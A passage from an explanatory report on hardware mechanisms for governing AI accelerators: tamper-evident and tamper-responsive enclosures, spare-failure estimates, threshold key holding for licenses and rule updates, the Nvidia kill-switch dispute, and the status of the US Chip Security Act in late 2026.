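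### Tamper-evident and tamper-responsive enclosures

A tamper-evident enclosure records an intrusion for someone to find later. Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing methods used to monitor nuclear materials, which rely on seals and round-the-clock cameras. Many data centers already have the cameras, and the enclosure probably doesn't need a battery or a mechanism to destroy anything. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods to accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years, and that operators could deploy the result within one to three years.

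Evidence of tampering has to come from the enclosure, because the server may not provide any. According to KU Leuven, the Battering RAM attack leaves no trace. The enclosure isn't perfect, though. Petrie and Aarne note that people have apparently defeated some Cold War seals, but they doubt that anyone could defeat the seals on a large share of a data center's accelerators unnoticed.

A tamper-evident enclosure suits a site that inspectors visit, if reversing or punishing a violation afterwards would still do some good. It doesn't protect against an owner who has stopped caring about inspections, such as a government that has seized the building. That case requires a tamper-responsive enclosure, which detects an intrusion and erases its keys or disables the hardware before the intruder can reach them. Such an enclosure needs sensors that never switch off, a power supply that the owner can't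 interrupt, and a response that works the first time.

### Detecting an intrusion

The established way to detect tampering is to embed a mesh made of a long, winding conductor in the enclosure's walls. A circuit constantly measures the conductor's resistance or capacitance (how much charge it holds at a given voltage), which changes if a drill cuts or disturbs it. The circuit needs a battery to keep measuring when the machine has no external power, such as in a truck or during a blackout. The enclosure has to respond to a dead battery as it would to an attack, because otherwise an attacker could wait for the battery to run down before drilling.

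Radio sensing also covers the space inside the walls. A transmitter sends a signal around the interior and a receiver measures the pattern of reflections, which changes when a foreign object enters. This could suit a large enclosure with openings a mesh can't easily cover. But tests of the prototype that Petrie and Aarne cite had used only metal probes, so they provide little evidence of how well it would detect a plastic or glass one.

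The third option derives a key from the enclosure. No two pieces of mesh have the same electrical properties, and a circuit can measure these small differences and turn them into a secret number. Engineers call this a physically unclonable function (PUF). When the machine starts, it measures the mesh, derives the key and uses it to decrypt its data. If someone has drilled through the wall, the measurements are different, the derived key is wrong and the data stays encrypted. The key doesn't exist while the machine is off, so an attacker can't steal it then, and no battery is needed.

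A physical unclonable function (PUF) alone may be too slow to stop an attack on a running machine, because deriving the key can take seconds, while active sensors respond in something closer to milliseconds. The key also has to exist inside the chip while the machine uses it, so designers would want an enclosure that keeps anyone from reaching the relevant circuits without first destroying the PUF.

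Petrie and Aarne propose adding sensors for light, radiation, voltage, temperature and the rate of temperature change. Each part of the sensor network could trigger the response independently, so an attacker couldn't succeed by disabling a single alarm. This would also cause more false alarms, since any one faulty sensor could set off the response. If each of 50 sensors had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year, a pod would have about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm that year.

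### Erasing keys or disabling the chip

The right response to tampering depends on the rule being enforced. If the aim is to protect a secret, such as a model's weights or a signing key, erasing it is enough and doesn't destroy the hardware. After a false alarm, an honest operator can load the model again. Others also need to learn of the erasure, or they might keep trusting a compromised accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator regularly send an "all OK" signal, so that inspectors can investigate any accelerator that stops sending it.

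To enforce a limit on what an accelerator does in future, the tamper response has to leave it unable to compute. Erasing keys is not enough, because an owner who wants to run an open model does not need the erased secrets and may want the interlock gone.

| Response | What it needs | Can it be added to existing accelerators? |
|---|---|---|
| Erase keys and data | Fast sensors and a battery | Yes |
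| Withhold a key that the accelerator needs to run | A PUF, and firmware or settings that exist only in encrypted form | Possibly |
| Damage the chip with excess voltage | Charged capacitors and some extra circuits on the board | Yes |
| Burn in permanent connections that block its operation | Thousands or millions of antifuses throughout the chip | No |
| Destroy the chip with heat | A reactive material on the chip's surface | Still experimental |

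An antifuse starts as a gap, and a high voltage turns it into a permanent connection. Spreading antifuses across the chip would make the damage very hard to repair, but the chip's designer would have to include them, and any change to an accelerator takes several years.

Withholding a key is less drastic, since it destroys nothing. But all accelerators of one type run much the same firmware, so an attacker who obtains a single unencrypted copy can use it on all of them. Petrie and Aarne point out that one disloyal employee at the manufacturer might be enough to leak one. The approach works much better for model weights, which the owner can encrypt separately for each pod.

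A false alarm does far more harm when the response is permanent, so a regulator might reasonably want the hardware to erase its keys at the first sign of tampering but disable the accelerators only when several sensors detect it. Waiting for several sensors would give an attacker slightly more time, which is a serious drawback if the attack takes only a few seconds.

### Getting the heat out

The devices with the best physical protection are small and can sit behind solid walls. An accelerator can't, because it has to shed a great deal of heat. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so the GPUs in a pod of 72 produce

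72 × 1,200 W = 86.4 kW

or about as much as 40 electric kettles, before counting the CPUs and switches. If the coolant may warm by 10°C on its way through, removing this heat takes roughly seven cubic meters of air a second or two liters of water. An opening that lets through seven cubic meters of air a second is a very large hole in a secure enclosure.

The enclosure could instead fit between each chip and its cooler, which would keep the coolant outside. But the protective layer would then have to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well, which leaves little room for a mesh.

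If the coolers are inside, either the coolant or its heat has to cross the enclosure wall. For air, Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path to the interior, and using radio to detect changes in the foam's shape. For liquid, pipes could pass through the wall with a similar barrier inside them. The neatest option is a closed loop of liquid inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop outside through a heat exchanger in the wall. No coolant then crosses the wall, but the sealed-in pump and liquid are hard to service.

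Nvidia's racks of 72 GPUs already use liquid cooling, so they are a better starting point than older air-cooled servers. Every design still has to keep the chips as cool as the original did, or they will slow down and probably fail sooner.

### How many spares a sealed pod needs

Parts fail anyway, and a useful published figure comes from Meta. While training its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the company recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days and attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems. Applying that share to all 466 gives about 363 hardware failures. The accelerators had run for a combined

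16,000 × 54 / 365 ≈ 2,367 years

so the rate was at most 363 / 2,367, or about 15% per accelerator per year. For a pod of 72, that is

72 × 0.153 ≈ 11 failures a year

This figure is an upper bound on the rate at which accelerators fail permanently, because some of the interruptions were planned, some hardware faults go away after a restart, and others were probably in cables or host machines. The true rate could be several times lower. But cables, CPUs and switches inside a sealed pod also fail, and spare accelerators can't replace them.

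The table gives the number of spares the pod needs for a 95% chance of still having 72 working accelerators, assuming that failures are independent, any spare can replace any failed accelerator, and idle spares don't wear out. This is more than the expected number of failures because the actual number varies randomly. Four years is about how long a generation of Nvidia chips has supplied most of the computing power in use.

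| Failures per accelerator per year | Expected in one year | Spares for one year | Expected in four years | Spares for four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.3% (ceiling from Meta's figures) | 11 | 17 | 44 | 55 |
| 5% | 3.6 | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| 1% | 0.7 | 2 | 2.9 | 6 |

At the maximum failure rate implied by the Meta figures, a pod that nobody may open for four years would have to start with 127 accelerators to keep 72 working, which is clearly uneconomic. At a failure rate of 1% a year, it would need six spares, which add about 8% to the number of accelerators. If the spares cost as much as the rest, that is still more than the 5% extra cost that Petrie and Aarne guess operators would accept under regulation. Whether anyone can afford to seal a pod permanently therefore depends mainly on the actual failure rate, for which the Meta figures give only an upper bound.

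The network also has to connect to the spares. Petrie and Aarne observe that this is simpler in Nvidia's rack, where every GPU connects to central switches, than in Google's TPU pods, where the chips form a grid and one dead chip disrupts the routes between others. Nvidia's switches would still need ports for the spares.

Tamper-evident enclosures have a large practical advantage here because people can open and reseal them. An inspector watches the repair, checks the parts that go in and applies a new seal. With 1,000 pods and a 5% annual failure rate, this would mean 3,600 supervised repairs a year, or about ten a day. Seven spares in each pod would cut this to little more than 1,000 visits a year, because most pods would need only one. The repair procedure needs careful design because someone could stage a fault as an excuse to open the enclosure.

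### The best enclosures so far

FIPS 140 is a US government standard for hardware that stores cryptographic keys, and its highest rating, level 4, requires the device to detect and respond to physical attack. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with this rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had extracted a key from an older IBM device.

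This record is encouraging but hard to interpret. Manufacturers publish little about their sensors, partly because secrecy makes attacks harder, so outsiders can't judge how well the devices would withstand a determined attacker. A state that had broken into one would also have good reason to hide it. The devices are also built to guard keys. They are far smaller than a rack and produce far less heat than an accelerator, so their record may not apply to AI hardware.

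Petrie and Aarne think that applying tamper-responsive enclosures to AI hardware still requires work. They want outside experts to attack the proposed enclosure under realistic conditions, and data-center staff to try working with it. They also suggest that governments with classified knowledge of hardware security may be better able to judge whether a strong enclosure of this kind is feasible.

They judge that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but they can't estimate the cost of defeating the enclosure on each additional device. That cost largely determines whether a rule on total computing power would be effective.

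### Is tamper evidence enough?

Ansari argues that governance hardware should be tamper-evident but doesn't have to be tamper-proof. Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors use seals, cameras and visits to check that states have not diverted nuclear material. Petrie and Aarne take a similar view of security in general, considering a system good enough if getting around it isn't worthwhile for most actors.

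Sampling strongly favors this argument when the rule concerns large amounts of computing. Suppose that a country has 1,000 sealed pods and wants to free 10,000 accelerators, which means opening 139 of them. If inspectors examine 20 pods at random, the chance that they pick at least one opened pod is

1 − (1 − 0.139)<sup>20</sup> ≈ 95%

Even if inspectors miss half of the tampering in the hardware they examine, the chance of detection is 76%. Seals of moderate quality can therefore protect a limit on volume, as long as the penalty for getting caught is heavy.

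But if the country opens only one pod, to copy the weights of a single model, the same inspection has a 2% chance of including that pod. The comparison with nuclear material also fails here, because diverted uranium needs further work before it becomes a weapon, so an inspector who discovers the loss in time can still raise the alarm. A thief can copy weights in seconds, and discovering the copying later does not undo the theft. Since most thieves are not states, an enclosure that erases its keys is worth having to protect secrets even if a state could defeat it.

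History also offers less support for deterrence than its advocates suggest. The Biological Weapons Convention is a poor example of an agreement that made cheating less attractive without perfect verification, though Petrie and Aarne cite it as one. It has no standing system of inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program for years after joining. Nuclear safeguards are a better precedent, and they depend on inspectors with a legal right to enter nuclear sites.

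When a government openly seizes pods, tamper response helps partly by reducing the number of working accelerators it gets. If the enclosures disabled their contents in half of all attempts to open them, a state that seized 1,000 pods would still have 36,000 working accelerators, with no usage rules enforced on any of them.

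## Who holds the keys

Interlocks, licenses and enclosures restrain the owner of the machines, but not whoever holds the private keys that control these mechanisms. A keyholder who signs licenses can stop other people's computers by refusing to sign, and one who approves software can cut off a model. A keyholder who updates a secure processor's rules can redirect the whole system, for example by adding a rule that copies customers' prompts to an outside server.

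### Four candidates

The chip maker already holds the key that signs its firmware. Secure boot accepts any firmware signed with that key, so Nvidia could in principle change how its GPUs behave wherever a customer installs an update. If Nvidia also signed the licenses, buyers would not have to trust anyone new. But a company has reason to be lenient with its largest customers, and it has no public mandate to decide who may run a model.

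| Key holder | What it could do alone | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Stop or change every chip of its own make | Already signs the firmware | Favors big customers; answers to one government |
| Model developer | Withhold its own encrypted models | Narrow power | Cannot restrain itself or its competitors |
| One government | Stop every licensed chip, at home and abroad | Courts and voters can hold it to account at home | Foreign buyers have no such protection |
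| Several parties jointly | Nothing, unless enough of them agree | No single party can abuse the key | Disagreement can stop everything |

The candidates are less independent than they appear in the table, because a government can order companies under its laws to sign or to refuse. The US government could, for example, control how Nvidia uses a key held at its headquarters. The chip maker could also use its firmware key to undo any key-sharing arrangement, unless the hardware required the other holders to approve new firmware too.

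### Any three of five

Threshold signing divides a private key into shares, so that a set number of holders have to cooperate to sign anything. The usual method hides the key in a curve. Suppose that the key is 7 and that five parties should hold shares, any three of which are enough. Choose a parabola that has the value 7 at *x* = 0, such as

*f*(*x*) = 7 + 2*x* + 3*x*<sup>2</sup>

and give the five holders its values at *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. Three points determine a parabola, so any three holders can work back to the key. The first three would calculate

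3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7

and holders two, three and four would calculate

6 × 23 − 8 × 40 + 3 × 63 = 7

Two holders can't recover the key, because parabolas through any two of the points can have any value at zero. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two shares reveal nothing about the key.

If the holders rebuilt the key on one computer, a thief could steal it there. In a threshold signature, each holder uses its share to compute part of the signature, and the parts combine into an ordinary signature that a chip can check with a single public key. An authorizer could therefore replace one key holder with five without changing the chips. But if one party creates the key and splits it, the others have to trust that it kept no copy. A procedure in which the five create the shares jointly is safer, because nobody ever has the whole key.

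Requiring more signatures makes improper approvals less likely but legitimate ones harder to obtain. Suppose that over the life of a chip each holder has a 10% chance of signing something it should not, because of theft, bribery or political pressure, and a 10% chance of being unable or unwilling to sign when it should. These figures are illustrative, and the table assumes that the holders fail independently.

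| Signatures required | Chance that enough holders wrongly sign | Chance that too few will sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

With a single key holder, the chances of abuse and of blocking would each be 10%, about twelve times as high as when three of five holders must sign. Requiring a fourth signature makes abuse much less likely but blocking much more likely.

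This arrangement assumes that the key holders are independent, which is doubtful. If the five holders include an American regulator, an American chip maker and an American developer, the US government might be able to compel the three signatures needed, and the arrangement would protect a foreign buyer no better than a single American key. Designers should therefore consider how many holders any one government could compel.

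Losing the key would be worse than a temporary refusal. If three of the five holders lost their shares for good, nobody could sign a license again. In Petrie's embedded off-switch, the manufacturer fixes the public key in the chip's circuits, so the chips could not be switched to a new one, and each would stop working when its last license ran out. A spare key would prevent this, but someone would have to guard it too.

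Which column of the table matters more depends on what a signature does. The main danger with a change of rules is that holders sign something harmful. But when a license expires, refusing to sign a new one shuts the machines down, so a high threshold makes a shutdown easier. If licenses needed four signatures out of five, any two holders could stop every chip by refusing to sign. Separate keys would make sense, with perhaps two or three signatures for an ordinary renewal and four or five for a change of rules. A low threshold for renewals would make it easier for a dishonest operator to get a license it didn't deserve, but that license would soon expire.

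### Changing the rules

Rules need updating because new models appear and people find ways around old filters. In the flexHEG design, Petrie and Aarne require that a device accept an update if and only if enough stakeholders, named in advance, have authorized it. Different kinds of update could need approval from different stakeholders, and an update could change the conditions for accepting later ones.

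Whoever proposed a new rule would publish its source code. After a reproducible build, the key holders would sign the hash of the compiled program. The secure processor would then install the rule and include it in later attestations. A waiting period between publication and installation would give outsiders time to object, though it would also delay an urgent fix.

The power to change the approval conditions needs special protection. If three of five key holders could change them, they could remove the other two and control every later update. One remedy is to require all five signatures for such a change.

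An owner might also refuse updates to keep an old, looser rule. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose giving updates limited lifetimes, which would force everyone to keep updating. To protect against abuse, they want updates to require a consensus of approvers or, alternatively, a supermajority. They also want a baseline set of rules to serve as both a fallback and a bill of rights. If the approvers could not agree and the current rules expired, the chips could return to the baseline instead of stopping.

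Petrie and Aarne also require that the system contain no backdoors for secret surveillance or control, and no deliberate flaws that let insiders bypass the rules. Third parties must be able to verify that the system works as expected. These bans cover only secret powers, so enough key holders could still openly approve a rule requiring every prompt to be recorded, unless the baseline prohibited it and no update could override the baseline.

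Key holders could also secretly sign a special update for one customer's machines. To prevent this, a device could refuse any update that is not in a public log. Web browsers already apply a similar test to the certificates that identify websites.

### A switch that can disable chips

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, announced that it had summoned Nvidia over the H20, a GPU Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export limits. The regulator asked Nvidia to explain the risk of backdoors in the chip and to submit documents. Its notice mentioned calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any.

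A few days later David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, published a blog post opposing backdoors, kill switches and spyware. He wrote that Nvidia's GPUs do not have kill switches or backdoors and should not have them, because such features would help hackers and hostile actors and damage trust in American technology. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device the US government promoted in 1993, for which it would have held spare keys. The government abandoned the chip after researchers found flaws in it. Reber also rejected the comparison with a phone that its owner can erase remotely, because that feature is optional and the owner controls it.

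This argument does not depend on Nvidia's commercial interest in it. Millions of accelerators could come to rely on the same few keys. An enemy who stole those keys could remove the restrictions on all of them, and one who merely blocked the signing of licenses could shut them all down, disrupting the hospitals, banks and power companies that depended on them. The key holders might also shut the chips down themselves in a trade dispute or a war. A foreign buyer who can get a similar chip without this mechanism avoids all of these risks. Every buyer who does so moves computing power out of the system, and those with the most to fear from the rules have the strongest reason to leave, so the mechanism could end up governing mainly buyers who would have followed the rules anyway.

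How many buyers would leave is unknown. Nvidia's recent results are poor evidence because export controls reduce its sales to China whatever is inside the chips. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that the company has told investors to expect no revenue from China. The H20 episode does show that suspicion of a switch can cause trouble for a manufacturer before anyone has built one.

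### How far the replies go

Supporters of hardware controls reply that the design should be open. Aarne and Petrie mention OpenTitan, seL4 and Caliptra, open projects for security chips and software that governments could fund and build on. They accept that publishing a design is not enough, because it can still contain a weakness that is hard to spot. Their examples are two public American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, in which people have suspected the National Security Agency of planting flaws. Aarne and Petrie therefore want rival states to design the system together and justify every choice to one another.

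If the rivals can't cooperate that closely, each bloc could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock down whenever the two disagreed. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device if they believed the blocs would not collude. Aarne and Petrie suggest that doubling the parts might raise the overhead from 5% to 10% of the cost, and they think the proposal could still be viable at that level. They also consider having each bloc build the enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want an enclosure the other could not defeat. They advise against doing the same with the secure processor, because one bloc could hide a flaw in the license mechanism and use it to restrict the other's chips.

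Open designs and audits are a good way to address fears of a hidden backdoor, as far as inspectors can confirm that the chips match the designs, but they don't address fears of an off-switch that everyone knows about. Sharing the keys among several parties makes it harder for one of them to abuse that switch or for a thief to gain control of it, but an attacker who finds a bug in the license check may not need a key at all.

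A more basic problem would remain even with perfect engineering. Other countries can restrain a country only if it holds too few key shares to renew its own licenses, but then they can also cut it off unfairly. No threshold avoids this, because the device can't distinguish a fair refusal from an unfair one.

A fallback to baseline rules would reduce the harm. For example, a pod with an expired license could still run models from a pre-approved list. A hospital using one of those models would then be unaffected by a dispute between the key holders. An operator that lost its license for breaking a rule would lose access only to unlisted models. This is a much weaker punishment, but buyers may find it easier to accept.

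Supporters can also offer buyers something in return. The original US *Chip Security Act* (Office of Representative Huizenga, 2025) argues that better detection of smuggling could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. For a buyer who would otherwise get few chips or none, better access could outweigh the risk, at least if the mechanism only reported the chips' location.

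### The law in December 2026

The Chip Security Act was close to passing in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it 42–0 in March, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from the Office of Senator Banks, reports that by July senators planned to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. Eastland reports that the last lawmaker who needed to consent did so on December 3, and that the three bills had changed little in the final negotiations. Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on it.

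Michigan congressman Huizenga offered his *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) to the House defense bill on June 28. It would give the Secretary of Commerce one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-center chips that companies send abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a country of concern.

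The text requires evidence about diversion, which does not necessarily involve new technology. The mechanism can be a location check, a periodic inspection, or a statement from a reliable company that it still controls all its chips. The text does not direct the Secretary to require a device that stops a chip outside a permitted area, a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. Its requirements do not apply to chips in the United States.

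The bill does not require a kill switch, as the CAIS Action Fund says, but it doesn't prohibit one either, and it leaves the Secretary's other powers in place. It also requires a study, due within two years, of further methods, including ways to prevent unauthorized use of chips. The Secretary could require improved mechanisms up to two years after that. If the bill became law in December 2026, the first of these might not arrive until December 2030.

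Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticizes these deadlines. The bill of May 2025 gave the Secretary 180 days to require the basic mechanisms, half the later limit. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, also points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a smuggler might have time to move the evidence. The June amendment also weakens the March text that Rehman quotes by changing "includes" to "may include" where the final rule covers a duty to report failed checks and tampering. It would also let the Secretary waive any requirement that unduly burdened American competitiveness, after finding that the waiver met further conditions and notifying Congress.

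The two other bills do not put usage rules into hardware. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips at Blackwell's level to China for at least 18 months, and would try to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips located in other countries. The Match Act covers chipmaking equipment.

The closest thing to a rule on use is a Commerce Department regulation that took effect on November 19. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), a data center abroad can now need a government license to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China, even if it already has the chips. The regulation restricts who may use the chips, but they keep working if the data center's operator disobeys it.

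Industry resistance to location checks has weakened. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him that location checks were feasible. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about it.

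At the end of November, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) to install Fleet Intelligence, software that can report where its GPUs are. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says that the software covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs and that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for refusing it. Reber had contrasted optional software with a backdoor. Fleet Intelligence is no longer optional for these customers, though reporting a chip's location is still very different from stopping it.

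### Chips already sold and open models

Those 100,000 GPUs are at most one or two percent of the seven million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs Nvidia had shipped by October 2025. Replacing the rest will take years, and an owner has little reason to install an update whose only effect is to let someone else stop the machine.

The Chip Security Act would do little about this. The June text applies to chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country, so a chip that is already abroad and stays with its owner seems to fall outside the main requirement. The Secretary could still verify the location and ownership of exported chips and keep a record of them.

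Other proposals for older chips also depend on knowing where the chips are. Petrie and Aarne consider retrofits especially important for countries that can't buy Nvidia's newest products, but an inspector has to find a pod before anyone can put an interlock on it. They also propose a registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centers, so that nobody could stockpile unprotected chips unnoticed. They would probably exempt consumer GPUs. They expect some malicious users to keep access to small amounts of unregistered computing power, but doubt that this would prevent control of the most powerful models.

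Open-weight models are harder to control because no key service can revoke access to weights that are already public. Secure processors could block these models, but only on the chips they control.

A few uncontrolled chips are enough to evade some usage rules. DeepSeek V3 fits comfortably on 16 H100s. Even if key holders somehow gained control of 99% of the four million Hopper GPUs, the remaining 40,000 could run about 2,500 copies of the model. Those copies would hardly affect a limit on the world's total volume of inference, but someone who wants an answer that a filter would have blocked needs only one.
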